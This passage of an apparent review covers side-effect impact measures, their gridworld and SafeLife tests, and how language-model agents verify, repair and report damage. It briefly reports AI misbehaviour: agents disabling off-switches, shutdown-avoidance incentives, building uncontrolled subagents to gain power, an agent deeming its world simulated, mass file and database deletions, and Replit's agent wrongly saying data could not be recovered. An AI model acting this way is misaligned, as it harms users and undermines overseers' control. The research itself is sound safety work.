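S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. For each state s, the measure calculates how much less reachable s is from the present state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. It then averages these losses over all states. In the database migration, deleting rows that the agent has already copied gets a small penalty, because the agent could copy them back. Deleting rows that exist nowhere else gets a much larger penalty, even if nobody has told the agent that customer records matter, because it makes every state containing those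 records unreachable.

*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total that the agent could earn under the i-th of these functions if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the definitions are

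Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward, and λ has the same role as β. Dividing by the scale turns the penalty into a proportion, which makes λ easier to interpret. In the paper's experiments, for example, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode. After that the agent could earn nothing under any auxiliary function, so the penalty equalled the scale. The total reward for reaching the goal was therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1.

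Random goals can protect things that nobody listed, because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint, for instance, interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor. In one test world, five random goals were enough.

The vertical bars in the penalty mean that gains count as well as losses. Suppose an agent is about to be shut down and disables the off-switch. It can now achieve more than if it had done nothing, so attainable utility preservation gives a large penalty, while a measure that counts only losses gives none. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage the agent from improving things.

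### Future tasks and low-impact AI

Side effects matter partly because people will want to do other things in the same environment later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) base their measure on this idea in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The agent gets an extra reward for how well it could carry out a second, randomly chosen task from the state in which it leaves the environment. If the agent has broken the vase, it can't earn any reward for a later task of putting flowers in the vase.

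In its basic form, this reward would give the agent a reason to take food away from a person, because no future task can involve food that someone has eaten. The paper therefore adds an imaginary reference agent that followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, during the first task. Both agents then set out for the goal of the second task, and the reward comes only when both have arrived. For task i, its value is

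Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps to the goal from the real agent's state s, and Nᵢ(s′) is the number from the reference agent's state s′. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the reference agent never reaches the goal, and the real agent gains nothing by taking the food. In a world without chance, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

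An earlier proposal was meant for much more powerful systems. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) give an AI the objective U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R is its impact and μ is the weight on that impact. They cap u so that no success at the task can outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact. The baseline for measuring impact is a world in which the AI never turned on. To make that world possible, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it.

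The AI then compares the two worlds on millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange:

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

X means that the AI turned on, and ¬X means that it did not. V_w is the list of values those facts take in a possible world w, and P is the AI's probability estimate. The hope is that no AI could seize power without shifting some of these probabilities.

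An AI with so little impact might be useless, so Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to allow a chosen effect. In one of them, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and judges its own output harmless. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

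### What the agent is compared with

The choice of baseline affects the agent's behaviour as much as the choice of deviation does. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt, which they call interference. In the migration, the same baseline could give the agent a reason to delete the 40 customers the sales clerk added.

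The *inaction baseline* is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase before it falls off the belt and breaks. The vase is broken in the inaction world, so it counts as a deviation as long as it stays intact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove the deviation. This is called offsetting. A migration agent might similarly move all the records and then move them back.

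Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized for each action only once, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. However, this baseline handles delayed effects poorly. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent avoids the penalty.

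A partial remedy is to compare a simulation in which the agent acts and then does nothing more with one in which it does nothing from the start. The falling vase then breaks in only one of the two simulations. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives an example where this still fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for opening the door, because in the simulation it never closes it. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

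### A surprise that removes two states

The following example, derived from the definitions and not from an experiment, shows what each baseline implies after an unexpected event. Suppose the world has five states, all reachable at the start, and the event makes two of them permanently unreachable. With undiscounted relative reachability, each lost state adds 1 to the sum and each remaining state adds 0, so a full penalty, averaged over the five states, is 2/5 = 0.4.

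| Baseline | Penalty if the agent caused the loss | Penalty if the loss would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Inaction | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, at later steps | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, an agent that causes the loss receives a penalty of 0.4 at that step. Afterwards, the baseline compares acting with doing nothing from a state where the two options are already gone, so the difference is zero. This baseline avoids most of the bad incentives, but it gives the agent no reason to check for past side effects or repair them.

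The other two baselines keep the penalty in place, but that isn't enough to motivate a repair. With undiscounted reachability, a state that the agent can still restore counts as reachable, so it never adds to the penalty. The 0.4 penalty is for a permanent loss, and the agent can't reduce it.

Discounting changes this. Let γᵣ be 0.9, and suppose the two states were one step away and are now ten steps away, because the agent would first have to restore a backup. The reachability of each falls from 0.9 to about 0.35, and the penalty is 2 × 0.55/5 = 0.22. With the inaction baseline, an agent that caused the damage incurs this penalty at every step until it restores the backup. With the starting-state baseline, it incurs the penalty even if a colleague made the change on purpose. With the stepwise baseline, it still has no reason to repair the damage. Attainable utility preservation would even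 penalise the repair slightly, because each step towards the backup changes what the agent can achieve compared with doing nothing.

An agent can be penalised only for effects that appear in its model of the world. If it wrongly believes that its deletion never ran, it calculates a penalty of zero. If it instead assigns a 30% probability to the loss of the two states, its expected undiscounted penalty with the inaction baseline is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Searching for the damage is worthwhile only if the agent could then repair it or avoid adding to it. An impact measure can therefore reward a search for unknown effects only if the agent represents its uncertainty about the state and can act on what it finds.

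Armstrong and Levinstein consider it helpful that effects the AI can't predict count for less, since this separates small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. After a surprise, however, the accidental effects are the ones that need attention. Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that an AI might modify the part of itself that estimates probabilities, which would change the penalty. The Mythos 5 case suggests that the penalty could fail without such a modification. Once the agent had convinced itself that the internet around it was simulated, a penalty calculated from its own beliefs would have been close to zero.

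### Tests in gridworlds

Most experiments with impact measures use gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by trial and error for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and deviation, and gave each combination its best value of β. The results largely matched the theory:

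- **Sushi.** With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. With the other two baselines, they left it alone.
- **Vase.** With the inaction baseline, agents using discounted relative reachability rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. The undiscounted version that counts only losses avoided this, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and costs nothing.
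- **Box.** In the box puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the shortest route to the goal pushes the box into a corner for good. Agents penalised only for losing the way back to the baseline state took that route with every baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility both prevented it.

Turner and colleagues similarly tested attainable utility preservation by changing one design choice at a time. They ran each version of the agent in five gridworlds, where it could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, undo its own rescue of a vase, or stop a pallet on its way to someone.

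| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| With the starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| With the inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Counting only losses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
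| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Relative reachability did worse here mainly because of its baseline and because it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used their design choices. Their own full method also had the advantage of a perfect model of the gridworld, which it used to plan nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the off-switch because it compared effects only one step ahead, and the effect of disabling the switch came later.

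The future-tasks paper used a harder puzzle in which collecting coins is irreversible and boxes stand in the way. With two boxes, an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start caused two side effects per episode, the same as an agent without that reward. Picking up a coin made returning to the start impossible, so the first agent lost its extra reward and had no further reason to be careful with the boxes. The future-tasks agent caused no side effects in this puzzle. In the sushi environment, however, it interfered with the sushi in every episode when it ran without the reference agent.

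All these worlds are tiny, and researchers designed most of them to expose a particular bad incentive. Passing these tests is a bare minimum, as Krakovna and colleagues say of their own. The exact future-tasks method also scaled poorly, running out of memory on a version of the coin puzzle with three boxes. An agent using a neural network to approximate the method caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

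### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a larger and less predictable test from Conway's Game of Life, where each square of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends on its neighbours. Small disturbances can spread a long way. An agent walks across the grid and earns points for creating patterns in blue areas or removing red patterns. It earns no points for green patterns, but many are fragile, and a careless agent destroys them. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing new yellow cells at random.

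To score side effects, the test runs the world for another 1,000 steps after the agent has finished, and does the same for a copy in which the agent never acted. It then compares where cells of each colour tend to be in the two runs, using a distance that grows with the number of cells out of place and how far they would have to move. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that developers use this score only for testing, because an agent trained to protect green cells would learn only to do that, not to avoid side effects in general.

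Their simple penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, helped somewhat on static levels. When agents had to create patterns on these levels, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 cut damage to green cells from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, while the share of the task completed fell from 0.48 to 0.42. At a weight of 2, damage fell to 0.13 and completion to 0.27.

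On levels with spawners, the penalty caused interference, as in the sushi problem but in a much richer environment. When agents had to remove patterns on these levels, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow cells from 0.09 to 0.91 and lengthened the average episode from 131 steps to 988. The agents kept destroying new cells to return the board to its starting state. In otherwise empty areas, they destroyed the spawners rather than let new patterns form.

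Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of possible states, so they could not assign a random reward to each one. Their agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent trained for a million steps to increase it, and then trained on the real task with a penalty for changing its ability to increase that number.

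| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% | 111% |

This is the best evidence that an impact measure can work beyond toy problems. The result with spawners is especially encouraging because the simple penalty usually left the agent with no reward there. But the agent still did a lot of damage, and the researchers can't fully explain the result. They had expected more auxiliary rewards to help, as in the gridworlds, but four or eight worked worse than one. The main comparison also tested agents on the levels they had trained on, but in a separate test on the first task, the method still reduced side effects when every episode used a new level.

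### Criticisms and replies

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that doing nothing isn't always safe. An agent that stops steering a car on a highway will probably crash. If the baseline is a crash, the agent isn't penalized for damage that the crash would have caused anyway. The future-tasks paper argues that a baseline need only represent what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalized for events it didn't cause. That works for the sushi example but not for the car, where the agent is responsible for what happens when it does nothing. An engineer could write a safe default, such as staying in lane, but would have to do so for each kind of task.

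**Offsetting**, where the agent undoes its own effects, is harder to settle because some of it is desirable. The agent should close the door it opened on the way to the shop, but it shouldn't put the rescued vase back on the belt. After a mistaken deletion, it should restore the lost records without undoing the rest of the migration. The future-tasks paper recommends comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This baseline encourages the agent to undo all its effects, so the paper also recommends rewarding it for every moment the task remains done.

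Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of the completed task from everything else the agent changed along the way. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at once and compares the whole plan with inaction. The agent would then have a reason to reverse recent changes but not old ones, which other people may have come to rely on.

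Relative reachability is hard to scale because its exact form compares every pair of states, and a world with a billion states has a billion billion pairs. The SafeLife results suggest that a single learned reward can sometimes replace all those comparisons.

Choosing the penalty weight, λ, remains a problem. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that this may not be safe, because a designer could lower the weight a million times while the AI does nothing, and the next reduction could skip past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. SafeLife did have a usable range. The agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving altogether at higher values.

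Relying on a world model causes problems even when the model is excellent. In a chaotic world, nearly every action eventually changes the weather, so an agent that predicts these changes incurs a large penalty for doing anything. Lindner and colleagues point out that the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting. Armstrong and Levinstein propose comparing probabilities instead of single histories. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots for breakfast and this swings a close election, the effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it and the probabilities barely change. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered the idea promising but knew of no working version.

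A small change can also be much worse than a large one. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the total mass of its waste. It would choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Naiff and Goel cite a more extreme case where an AI's actions slightly shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact were measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. A designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but then has to do part of the work that impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

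Naiff and Goel also describe a loophole in measures that stop an agent from gaining power. These measures apply only to what that agent itself can do. The agent may be able to build a second agent that it doesn't control, and the second agent can gain power without adding to the first one's penalty.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a high penalty as a sign that it should ask its designer, instead of subtracting the penalty from its reward. The penalty's weight would then matter less, and a person could decide whether the change was harmful, useful or part of the job. The agent would still have to notice the change first.

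### Impact measures for language-model agents

A language model working on a company's files has no list of possible states and no table of Q-values, so these formulas can't be applied directly. Some benchmarks count these agents' unauthorised actions instead. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the attainable utility penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from other evaluators, such as smaller language models, and adjust the weight as the agent works.

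They tested this in a text adventure game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing the actions. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each scored the available actions on one ethical concern, such as honesty or preventing harm. The game has no option to do nothing, so they used the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. Without a penalty, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target rate of 15%, the violation rate fell to 12.7% with no apparent loss of reward. The average reward was 55.5, but the difference is too small to mean much over ten runs of 100 steps.

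The method partly solves the problem of choosing a weight by raising it after each violation and lowering it when there is none. In the game, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations at every step. An agent that has deleted the wrong records may get no such feedback, and until someone detects the loss, the weight keeps falling and the agent becomes less cautious.

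## Checking the state of the world, repairing damage and resuming

A penalty for side effects does not address damage that nobody has found. To find it, the agent has to check the environment directly, because a tool's response can be wrong about what the tool did.

### Why a response can differ from its effect

Suppose an agent tells a mail service to send a new customer a welcome email. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues list four kinds of fault that can mislead it:

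- Timeout after dispatch: the service sends the email, but the agent stops waiting before the confirmation arrives.
- Delayed visibility: the service sends the email, but the Sent folder takes two minutes to show it, so an agent that looks immediately finds nothing.
- Partial success: the agent asks for ten emails and the service sends six, perhaps with a response that reports success.
- Conflict with another writer: the request fails because a colleague has changed the customer's record since the agent last read it.

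A plain retry sends a second email in the first two cases and six duplicates in the third. In the fourth, it repeats a request based on an outdated record.

Agents don't reliably check what happened before deciding what to do next. In *AGIBenchmark* (2026), agents received an ambiguous reply in 310 runs. They successfully looked up the affected object before any retry in 63 of these, retried first in 12, and did neither in 235. Leading models did much better in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, usually checking after a timeout, but every instruction in that study ended by asking for each action to happen exactly once.

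### Verify before retrying

Developers can put the check in a wrapper, a layer of software between the model and the tool, so that it runs even if the model doesn't initiate it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built such a wrapper from a postcondition, a verifier and an idempotency key.

The postcondition C(S′) is true only if the world state after the action, S′, contains every intended effect. For recording an invoice, it is

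C(S′) = [row exists] ∧ [row has the right invoice number] ∧ [row has the right amount]

A test that stopped at "row exists" would accept a half-written row with no amount.

The verifier is a read-only check of the postcondition that returns true, false or unknown. It returns unknown when, for example, the Sent folder it reads may be out of date.

The wrapper computes the idempotency key from the request:

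k = hash(agent, type of action, payload, time bucket)

The hash function always turns the same inputs into the same key, so a server that supports keys can recognise a retry and ignore it. The wrapper then works as follows:

1. Send the action with key k.
2. Read the response. If it is a clear success or a clear failure, return that result to the agent.
3. If the response is ambiguous, wait, then run the verifier.
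4. If the verifier returns true, return success without retrying.
5. If it returns false, send the action again with the same key.
6. If it returns unknown, send nothing and go back to step 2.
7. After N passes, return failure.

The last step of the published algorithm is a mistake. If the wrapper retries on its final pass, it returns failure without checking whether the retry worked. It also returns failure if the final answer was unknown. An agent that receives "failure" for a payment that went through may reasonably order the payment again. If the next time bucket has begun by then, the new request gets a new key and the server pays twice. The wrapper should verify once more after the last retry and be able to return "unknown".

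A longer time bucket would reduce that risk, but if the bucket lasts a day, a customer who intends to make the same payment twice that day can make only one.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the wrapper in a simulator with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer and send exactly one welcome message. In the other, it had to record an invoice. The simulator injected the four kinds of fault at three levels. At the highest level, the probability was 35% for a timeout, 25% for delayed visibility, 15% for partial success and 10% for a conflict. They ran each combination of task, level and method 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

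| Task and fault level | Success: plain retry | Success: wrapper | Runs with duplicates: plain retry | Runs with duplicates: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

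The wrapper reduced duplicates at every level, although two of the six reductions (customer activation at low and medium) narrowly miss statistical significance at 5%. The comparison is biased in the wrapper's favor, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys. The 100% success rates are also less impressive than they look, because the published postcondition for activating a customer covers status and activation time but not the number of messages. An activation that sent two welcome messages could therefore still count as a success.

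A separate experiment on customer activation compared three methods. Plain retry succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in about 42%. Checking and then retrying succeeded in about 72% and produced duplicates in about 28%, while checking without ever retrying succeeded in about 80% and produced duplicates in about 20%. Retrying added nothing, probably because many of the simulated faults occurred after the action had taken effect, and each retry was another chance for a fault. Retries would help more where many requests never reach the server.

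These results come from one small model and two short workflows, and the researchers wrote both verifiers by hand. A company could write verifiers for its payments and emails, but nobody will have written postconditions for most of what a general-purpose coding agent does.

### When a check can't settle the question

How much a check helps depends on when the fault occurs. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by interrupting four workflows at different points. The table gives the share of runs that recovered, counting only those where the agent could complete the same task without a fault.

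| When the fault struck | Plain retry | Retry with keys | Verify, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 46% | 75% |

An agent can detect damage and still have no permitted way to repair it. Only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment, ever recovered from an interruption partway through a change. A public catalogue showed that the new service was already running, so the agent could move on to redirecting traffic. In a workflow that used Git, the version-control system, a leftover lock file blocked further commands, and the recovery method had no step for removing it. A database migration also failed because some of the new tables existed but didn't match the database's catalogue.

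A request still in transit is harder to handle because its effect isn't visible yet. The leading models in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was late. The paper proves that checking cannot fully solve this. Suppose the request is lost for good in one world and takes effect after a delay δ in another. Until it takes effect, every check gives the same result in both. To always finish the job in the first world, an agent must resend the request within some time T. If δ is longer than T plus the time changes take to become visible, the agent also resends in the second world, and the action happens twice.

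An agent can avoid this by waiting if it knows the longest possible delay. When every late request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 minutes. Software that used keys for every action got 94% right in a minute and a half.

Keys work here because the late request and the retry carry the same one, so the server ignores whichever arrives second. None of the 432 late-request cases where an agent reused the original key produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had carried no key, 68% of retries caused a duplicate. The agent therefore has to attach a key to its first attempt. The server also has to support keys, and many servers don't. When Sah and colleagues added that support to all twelve of their test workflows, recovery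 after a lost reply rose from 33% to 97%.

Letting software manage the key is safer than leaving it to the model. Liu and colleagues gave the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key alongside an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". But software can cause duplicates too. Many client libraries silently resend failed requests. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, this cut the share of runs without errors or duplicates from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate already existed before the model saw any response.

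A misleading check can be worse than no check. The leading models duplicated 31% of the unprotected actions affected by faults when they could check only through a search or list that updated slowly, compared with 13% when they had no way to check, because they then asked the operator in 87% of cases. The simulated operator always knew the truth, which makes asking look better than it would be in practice. Still, an agent does better when it knows that it can't tell whether an action took effect. When the software announced that it would verify before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked about late requests in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

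Some outcomes can't be known yet when an agent checks. *FinalityBench* includes 45 pairs of unsettled payments. The two payments in each pair look the same in all four systems the agent can read, but one will settle and the other will fail.

### Checking whether anything else changed

A postcondition covers only the effects that the agent intended. To find other effects, the agent can compare snapshots of the environment from before and after the action. It sets aside the changes that it meant to make and those that somebody else made, and treats whatever is left as a possible side effect. The agent, or the software around it, therefore has to take the first snapshot before anything seems wrong. Working out who made each change is a practical version of the baseline problem, and usually requires a log of who did what.

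Comparing snapshots can't reveal something that happened and was then reversed. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one payment, the final balance is correct, but the customer was still charged twice, which is how *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* counts it. A payment log would contain both charges and the refund. Logs also have gaps. When Claude Code deleted 48,218 files, a list of its tool calls would have contained only a single script.

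An agent can't check everything, so it has to decide where to look. A sensible order is to start with whatever its last action named and work outwards. After deleting customer records, the agent would check those records first, then anything the database changes along with them, since many databases can be set up to delete a customer's orders along with the customer. It would then check the systems that read the records, such as billing.

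The agent's permissions roughly limit where it needs to check, since it can't have directly changed anything it had no permission to change. It needs to go by its actual permissions, which may be broader than anyone intended, as they were in the PocketOS case. Narrow permissions therefore reduce the checking needed as well as the possible damage. They don't limit indirect effects, such as what people do after reading a mistaken email. Within these limits, the agent should keep widening its search as long as the cost-benefit rule for checking justifies another check.

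### The gap between a check and an action

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage. While a browser agent is deciding where to click, an advertisement loads over the spot it chooses, and the click opens the advertisement.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If s₁ is the state when the agent looked and s₂ the state when it acts, the problem arises when

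s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

Here Bind(a, s) is what action a refers to in state s. The command "Delete the 50,000 oldest rows" fits this definition. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that any outside process that changes the environment between two of the agent's steps can have the same effect as an attack.

Language models make the gap unusually long because they may take several seconds to choose an action. Jiang and colleagues shortened it from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second by using software that recorded every change to the page while the model was deciding, then checked this record immediately before the click. If a change could affect the click, the software cancelled the click and notified the user.

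An agent can rule out changes between its check and its action only if a single operation does both. Browsers don't offer agents such an operation, because a web page can't be frozen from outside, but databases do. An agent can tell a database to delete particular customers' records only if they haven't changed since the agent copied them, and the database checks and deletes in one step.

### What a rollback can and can't undo

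After a crash, a database must work out which changes took effect, much like an agent that has lost its connection, and it uses a log of its changes to do so. *InnoDB Recovery*, from the manual for the MySQL database, describes the order of repairs. The database first applies any logged changes that hadn't reached its data files, and it accepts no connections until this is done. It then rolls back unfinished transactions, which are groups of changes that must take effect together or not at all. New work can begin during the rollback, but locks may prevent it from using the affected data. The rollback can take three or four times as long as the transaction had been running before the crash.

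An agent could follow the same order by establishing what happened, then setting aside whatever is unfinished, and only then returning to unrelated work. But crash recovery restores everything the database had committed, including mistakes. If an agent deletes the wrong 50,000 customer records and the deletion commits, the records are still gone after a restart. To get them back, someone has to restore an earlier backup and replay the log to just before the deletion. This works only if the company had turned on the right log before making the backup.

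Some actions can't be undone. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, who has read it. The agent can still send an apology, which may help. Engineers call such a follow-up a compensating action. A refund is a much better one, since it at least returns the money.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with compensating actions. Its system saves *statepoints*, versions of the environment that an agent or its user can return to. Each statepoint contains the files and running processes in the agent's sandbox and a position in the list of the agent's calls to outside services. To roll back, the system restores the sandbox and reverses the outside calls made since the statepoint, starting with the most recent. To make database changes reversible, it saves the old values of the affected rows in the same transaction as each change.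 It refuses any request that it wouldn't be able to reverse.

After a rollback, the agent keeps its memory of what it tried, because that may help it avoid the same mistake. That memory also describes files that no longer exist, so the system tells the agent that a rollback has happened and describes the restored state.

All this adds little time. Saving a statepoint after every tool call added 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and less than 3% for 16 software build and configuration tasks. In 50 database tasks, it added 3%, including the time spent reversing changes to a remote database. The system does most of the saving while the model is working out its next step. Copying everything each time, as a more conventional system would, added 20% to the administration tasks and 59% to the build tasks.

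The system's limited scope is the larger problem. For outside services, the prototype can reverse only database commands, and an agent whose job is to send email would need an exception to the rule against irreversible requests. Guo and colleagues also assume that nobody else changes the agent's part of the remote data. If an agent edits a customer's record and a sales clerk then corrects the phone number, restoring the old record would erase the correction.

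### Whether to repair or report

The agent that caused the damage may be the wrong one to repair it. Vanlightly argues that an agent with a mistaken picture of the world is likely to base its repair on the same mistake. When Gemini CLI lost a user's files and he asked it to reverse the operation, it searched for them in a folder that had never existed. An agent can also give up too early. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't roll back his deleted database, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

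An agent can reasonably make a repair itself when it has confirmed the current state with a new check, the repair is part of its task, and someone could undo it if it turned out to be wrong. Finishing an interrupted deletion that the user ordered usually meets these conditions. Restoring last night's backup over a live database doesn't, because it would erase all the changes other people have made since.

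Sometimes the agent should change nothing. When a computer deletes a file, the contents often stay on the disk until something else overwrites them, so downloading recovery tools may overwrite the file the agent hopes to recover. After a suspected break-in, the altered files and logs are evidence. If the agent doesn't know what caused the damage, a repair may remove the only clue, and the damage may happen again.

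If an agent's own script is still causing damage, such as deleting files, the agent should stop the script immediately and diagnose the problem afterwards.

A repair that nobody asked for can be a new side effect. Suppose an agent discovers that it has charged a customer $200 twice and refunds one payment. If a bookkeeper has already refunded the duplicate, the company loses $200 it was owed. The agent that deleted a user's home directory was also trying to undo an earlier error. Even a correct repair can do harm if the agent doesn't report it, since the customer may call about two charges that nobody at the company knows about.

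The agent should therefore report the damage in either case. A useful report describes what the agent sent and when, what it has confirmed, what it still doesn't know, and what it has left alone. The migration agent, for example, could write, "I sent the deletion at 10:42 and don't know how much of it ran."

### The database migration, step by step

The migration agent has copied 50,000 of the company's 100,000 customer records, sent the command to delete the originals, and lost its connection. A sales clerk is still adding customers to the old database.

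1. **Stop writing.** The agent sends no more deletions. It gets the numbers of the 50,000 customers it copied from the new database, so that from now on it can refer to particular customers instead of "the oldest rows".

2. **Find out whether the deletion is still running.** The agent reconnects and asks the server which commands are active. If the database is PostgreSQL, it may be able to ask what happened to a particular transaction. The Build's *commitment issues* explains how to do this with a function called txid_status. According to *0001 Introduce txid status bigint to get status of an xac.patch* (2016), the function reports a transaction as in progress, committed or aborted, and returns nothing if the transaction is too old. The developers' note in *Is txid_status() actually safe?* adds that it works "provided that you don't wait too long to ask". The agent needs the transaction's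 number, which it should have requested before the connection dropped, and this server may use a separate transaction for each batch. Suppose one batch is still running. The user ordered this deletion, so the agent lets it finish.

3. **Check the intended effect.** The agent looks up its 50,000 customers in the old database and finds 30,000 of them. The deletion broke off after 20,000.

4. **Check for other changes.** The old database has 80,040 rows. The 30,000 leftovers and the 50,000 customers that the agent hasn't copied yet account for all but 40, and the log shows that the clerk added those. The agent also counts the orders, in case the database deletes them along with customers. The number matches the count it made before the deletion, allowing for new orders in the log.

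5. **Finish the deletion.** The agent confirms that the 30,000 copies are intact in the new database. It then sends a command that lists these customers by number and deletes each row only if it hasn't changed since the agent copied it. The command deletes 29,997 rows. The other three customers have changed their addresses, so the agent copies their records again before deleting the old ones. No single transaction covers both databases, so something could still damage the copies between the check and the deletion. A backup of the old rows would protect against that.

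6. **Resume.** The agent confirms that all 50,000 customers are in the new database and none are left in the old one. The second half of the job is now 50,040 customers, so the original plan would leave 40 behind. More will arrive while the clerk keeps working, so the agent asks the user to have new customers entered in the new database from now on. It also mentions the interruption in its final report.

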